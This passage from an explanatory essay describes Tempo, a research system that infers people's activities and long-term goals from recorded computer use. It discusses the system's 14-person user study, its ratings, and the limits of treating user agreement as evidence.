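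3. Activities are recurring patterns of actions with a shared motive. The model proposes groups based on what the actions were about and when they happened. It then compares each group with the existing activities and matches, updates, merges or adds it. An activity remains provisional until it recurs.
4. Strivings bring together activities that seem to serve the same long-term pursuit. The model drafts a set, then criticises and revises its draft, looking for duplicates, finishable projects and claims that the behaviour doesn't support.

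An action can belong to several activities, and an activity to several strivings. Task Model Induction gives each activity only one task, but Tempo could record that Russell's author was reading for both an essay and a lecture.

One of the researchers used Tempo on their own computer. Over several days they watched classical music performances, ordered food, looked into health-monitoring services and followed election news. Tempo grouped these actions into one activity, managing homesickness and cultural identity. It combined this activity with research into health monitoring for the family, and inferred that the researcher was striving to preserve cultural identity and family ties while living abroad.

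This may well be right, but someone who orders food could also just be hungry. Tempo relies on the language model's general knowledge of people, whereas the inverse planning programs calculate how probable an action would be under each explanation. Each level of Tempo also takes the descriptions from the level below as evidence, so a doubtful guess about an activity can become the basis for a confident claim about someone's life.

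Strivings can also be means. Another of the researcher's strivings was to meet the requirements of a PhD to keep their standing and funding, so its description already names the ends it serves. Tempo checks whether a pursuit recurs, shows up in behaviour and covers several activities, but not whether the person would drop it if they could get its result another way.

### What the person contributes

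Before the recording starts, the user answers twelve questions about their roles, typical weekday, sources of stress, recent life changes and similar matters. Tempo uses the answers at every level. Sapkota and colleagues emphasise that they don't ask people to state their goals, but six of the questions come close, asking what matters most to the person, or concerns them most, in work, relationships, personal growth, health, finances and education.

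Afterwards, the user can correct the hierarchy by rewording a striving or activity, moving an activity to another striving, merging two items, or removing one that is wrong. In one case, Tempo had classified messages about ethics paperwork and paper coordination as an effort to build professional visibility. The researcher opened the activity, saw the evidence for it and removed it. Tempo then moved the messages to a research activity and merged two strivings into one.

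A user's edits constrain all later inferences. Tempo labels the edited items in the instructions it gives the language model, and separate code blocks any change to those items, so the model can't undo a correction even if it fails to follow the instructions. This prevents the program from reintroducing a goal that the user has rejected. It also treats the user as infallible, because in Bayesian terms an edited striving has a probability of 1, which no later behaviour can lower. The researchers suggest that future versions could alert users when new behaviour departs from an earlier edit.

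### A week with 14 people

Sapkota and colleagues recruited 19 people by word of mouth and through their institution's internal channels, and 14 provided enough data. Eight of the 14 were PhD students and three were postdoctoral researchers. Tempo ran on participants' laptops for seven days alongside two reduced versions. One had no access to the self-description. The other also lacked the hierarchy, so it inferred strivings directly from recent observations. Participants then rated the results, which they had not seen before, from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree).

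| Average rating | Full Tempo | No self-description | No self-description or hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each striving: accurate | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Each striving: currently matters to me | 1.46 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| Each striving: average of four ratings | 1.24 | 1.14 | 1.19 |
| Whole set: captures what I am trying to achieve | 1.50 | 1.29 | 0.93 |
| Whole set: reflects what matters to me | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
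| Whole set: average of three ratings | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

The researchers used a statistical model to adjust for differences between participants and for the number of strivings each version produced. After these adjustments, the self-description improved the quality of individual strivings by an estimated 0.290 points (95% confidence interval 0.026 to 0.571). The unadjusted averages differ by only 0.10, so most of the gain appears only after the adjustment. The simplest version had the highest accuracy rating.

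The case for the hierarchy is stronger. It made the set as a whole more representative by 0.721 points (interval 0.099 to 1.343), even though the versions with a hierarchy produced fewer strivings. The item about what matters includes the words "not just what I happen to do", which is close to the distinction between ends and means. Its average ratings were 0.57 and 0.79 with the hierarchy and 0.07 without it. But even the higher ratings are below 1, the mildest form of agreement, and with 14 people each average has a standard error of about 0.5.

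For example, one participant was developing a game. The simplest version described his striving as refining how the game felt to play. Full Tempo described it as using independent game development to establish a professional identity outside his formal studies. The second description gives a reason for the work, but it is also a much bolder guess.

The hierarchy was most helpful for editing. Participants edited one set of strivings with the activities and actions shown underneath, and another set with only the screenshots. Across seven ratings of the editing experience, they preferred the hierarchy by 0.969 points. They rated their understanding of why Tempo had generated each goal at 2.14 with the hierarchy and 0.00 with the screenshots. The two sets came from different versions of the program, so some of the difference may be due to the strivings themselves. Two participants preferred the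 screenshots, one of them because that view was simpler.

Each person had only one editing session, at the end of the week. The study therefore shows that people could find and change what they disagreed with, but not that their edits improved later inferences.

Tempo also made recurring errors. It merged unrelated activities because they looked similar or happened at about the same time. The strivings it inferred leaned towards work, even though participants said that much of what mattered most to them, including their health and relationships, happened away from the computer. The program sometimes gave the self-description too much weight and confidently inferred strivings that the behaviour didn't support. One participant objected, "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer."

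### Whether agreement shows the truth

The ratings measure how well people thought a description of themselves fitted. One participant exclaimed, "How the hell did it even know this". But people also accept vague descriptions of personality, such as those in horoscopes, as uniquely their own, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. Sapkota and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and saw several participants accept strivings without checking the evidence because they found them validating.

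The risk is greater when participants resemble one another. A striving to become a reliable member of a research community would suit most people in this study. The researchers could have measured the effect by mixing each person's strivings with some inferred for other participants and counting how many of the others' strivings each person accepted.

That count determines how much someone's agreement should raise an observer's confidence. Suppose the observer is 50% sure of a striving, and people accept 90% of true ones. If they also accept 70% of false ones, agreement raises the observer's confidence only to 56%. If they accept 20% of false ones, it rises to 82%. When people accept nearly everything, their objections are more informative than their agreement. With the 70% figure, a rejection would lower the observer's confidence to 25%.

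Some of the agreement may also come from the questionnaire. Someone who writes that family matters most to them will probably recognise a striving about family. Testing a version of Tempo that received only the twelve answers, and no screenshots, would show how much the week of recording added.

People can also be wrong when they agree after careful thought, because they may not know their own motives. One participant who rejected a striving couldn't offer a replacement and said, "I don't really know what the goal is myself". Another said one version described them in words they would never have chosen, but "should consider using in the future". That participant may have learned something about themselves or adopted a flattering suggestion. If they live by the description, it could become true even if it was false when Tempo produced it.

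The recording changed people's behaviour as well. One participant worked harder than usual, another suppressed distractions and a third blocked WhatsApp. This makes the record less typical, but the changes may be useful evidence, since people probably cut back on activities they don't endorse. Bob, for example, might smoke less with a camera running. A few participants became less aware of the program during the week, so with a longer record an observer could compare what people do while they feel watched with what they do later.

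An observer can rely more on people's answers to narrower questions. The student may not know why they study, but they probably know whether they ever considered an apprenticeship and how likely they think they are to pass. They can also say whether they would take the job if it were offered without the course. That answer is only a prediction, but the observer can compare it with what the student does if such an offer comes.

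### What a list of strivings leaves out

How much a machine must learn about a person's goals depends on what the machine is for. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* contrasts a machine that learns someone's subgoals, such as scheduling an appointment, with one that learns their preferences about the very long term. The first can help without learning why the person wants the appointment. The second might pursue subgoals quite different from the person's own for months or years, so it must learn their ends and how they would weigh them against each other.

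Even a modest assistant soon needs to know how a person weighs one goal against another. The researcher who tested Tempo was looking at a safety-monitoring service for their family late at night, with a deadline approaching. An assistant built on Tempo identified a conflict between family ties and the PhD. It suggested setting aside 30 minutes before the next assignment to finish evaluating the service and send their parents an update. The strivings show that the researcher cares about both, but not whether they would rather spend that half hour on family or on the deadline, and two people with the same strivings could reasonably want opposite advice.

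There are too many possible questions for the assistant to ask them all. Full Tempo produced about five strivings per person. If each could turn out in four ways, from badly to well, there would be 1,024 combinations and more than 500,000 pairs to compare. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that the possible comparisons are infinite, so nobody can choose which to ask about without a theory of what values are and how they are structured. A record of behaviour at least provides a starting point, because it shows where someone's pursuits compete for the same evening or money.

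The shortcut test can also measure trade-offs if the observer varies the offer. Suppose a student values the job after the one-year course at 10, discounts by a factor of 0.9 a year, and also enjoys the course to an unknown degree. The observer asks about increasingly attractive jobs that start now without the course, until the student would skip it. If the student switches when the immediate job is worth 12, the course itself is worth 12 − 0.9 × 10 = 3 to them. An observer who wrongly assumed a discount factor of 0.8 would estimate 4, so the observer needs a planning model to interpret even a direct answer.
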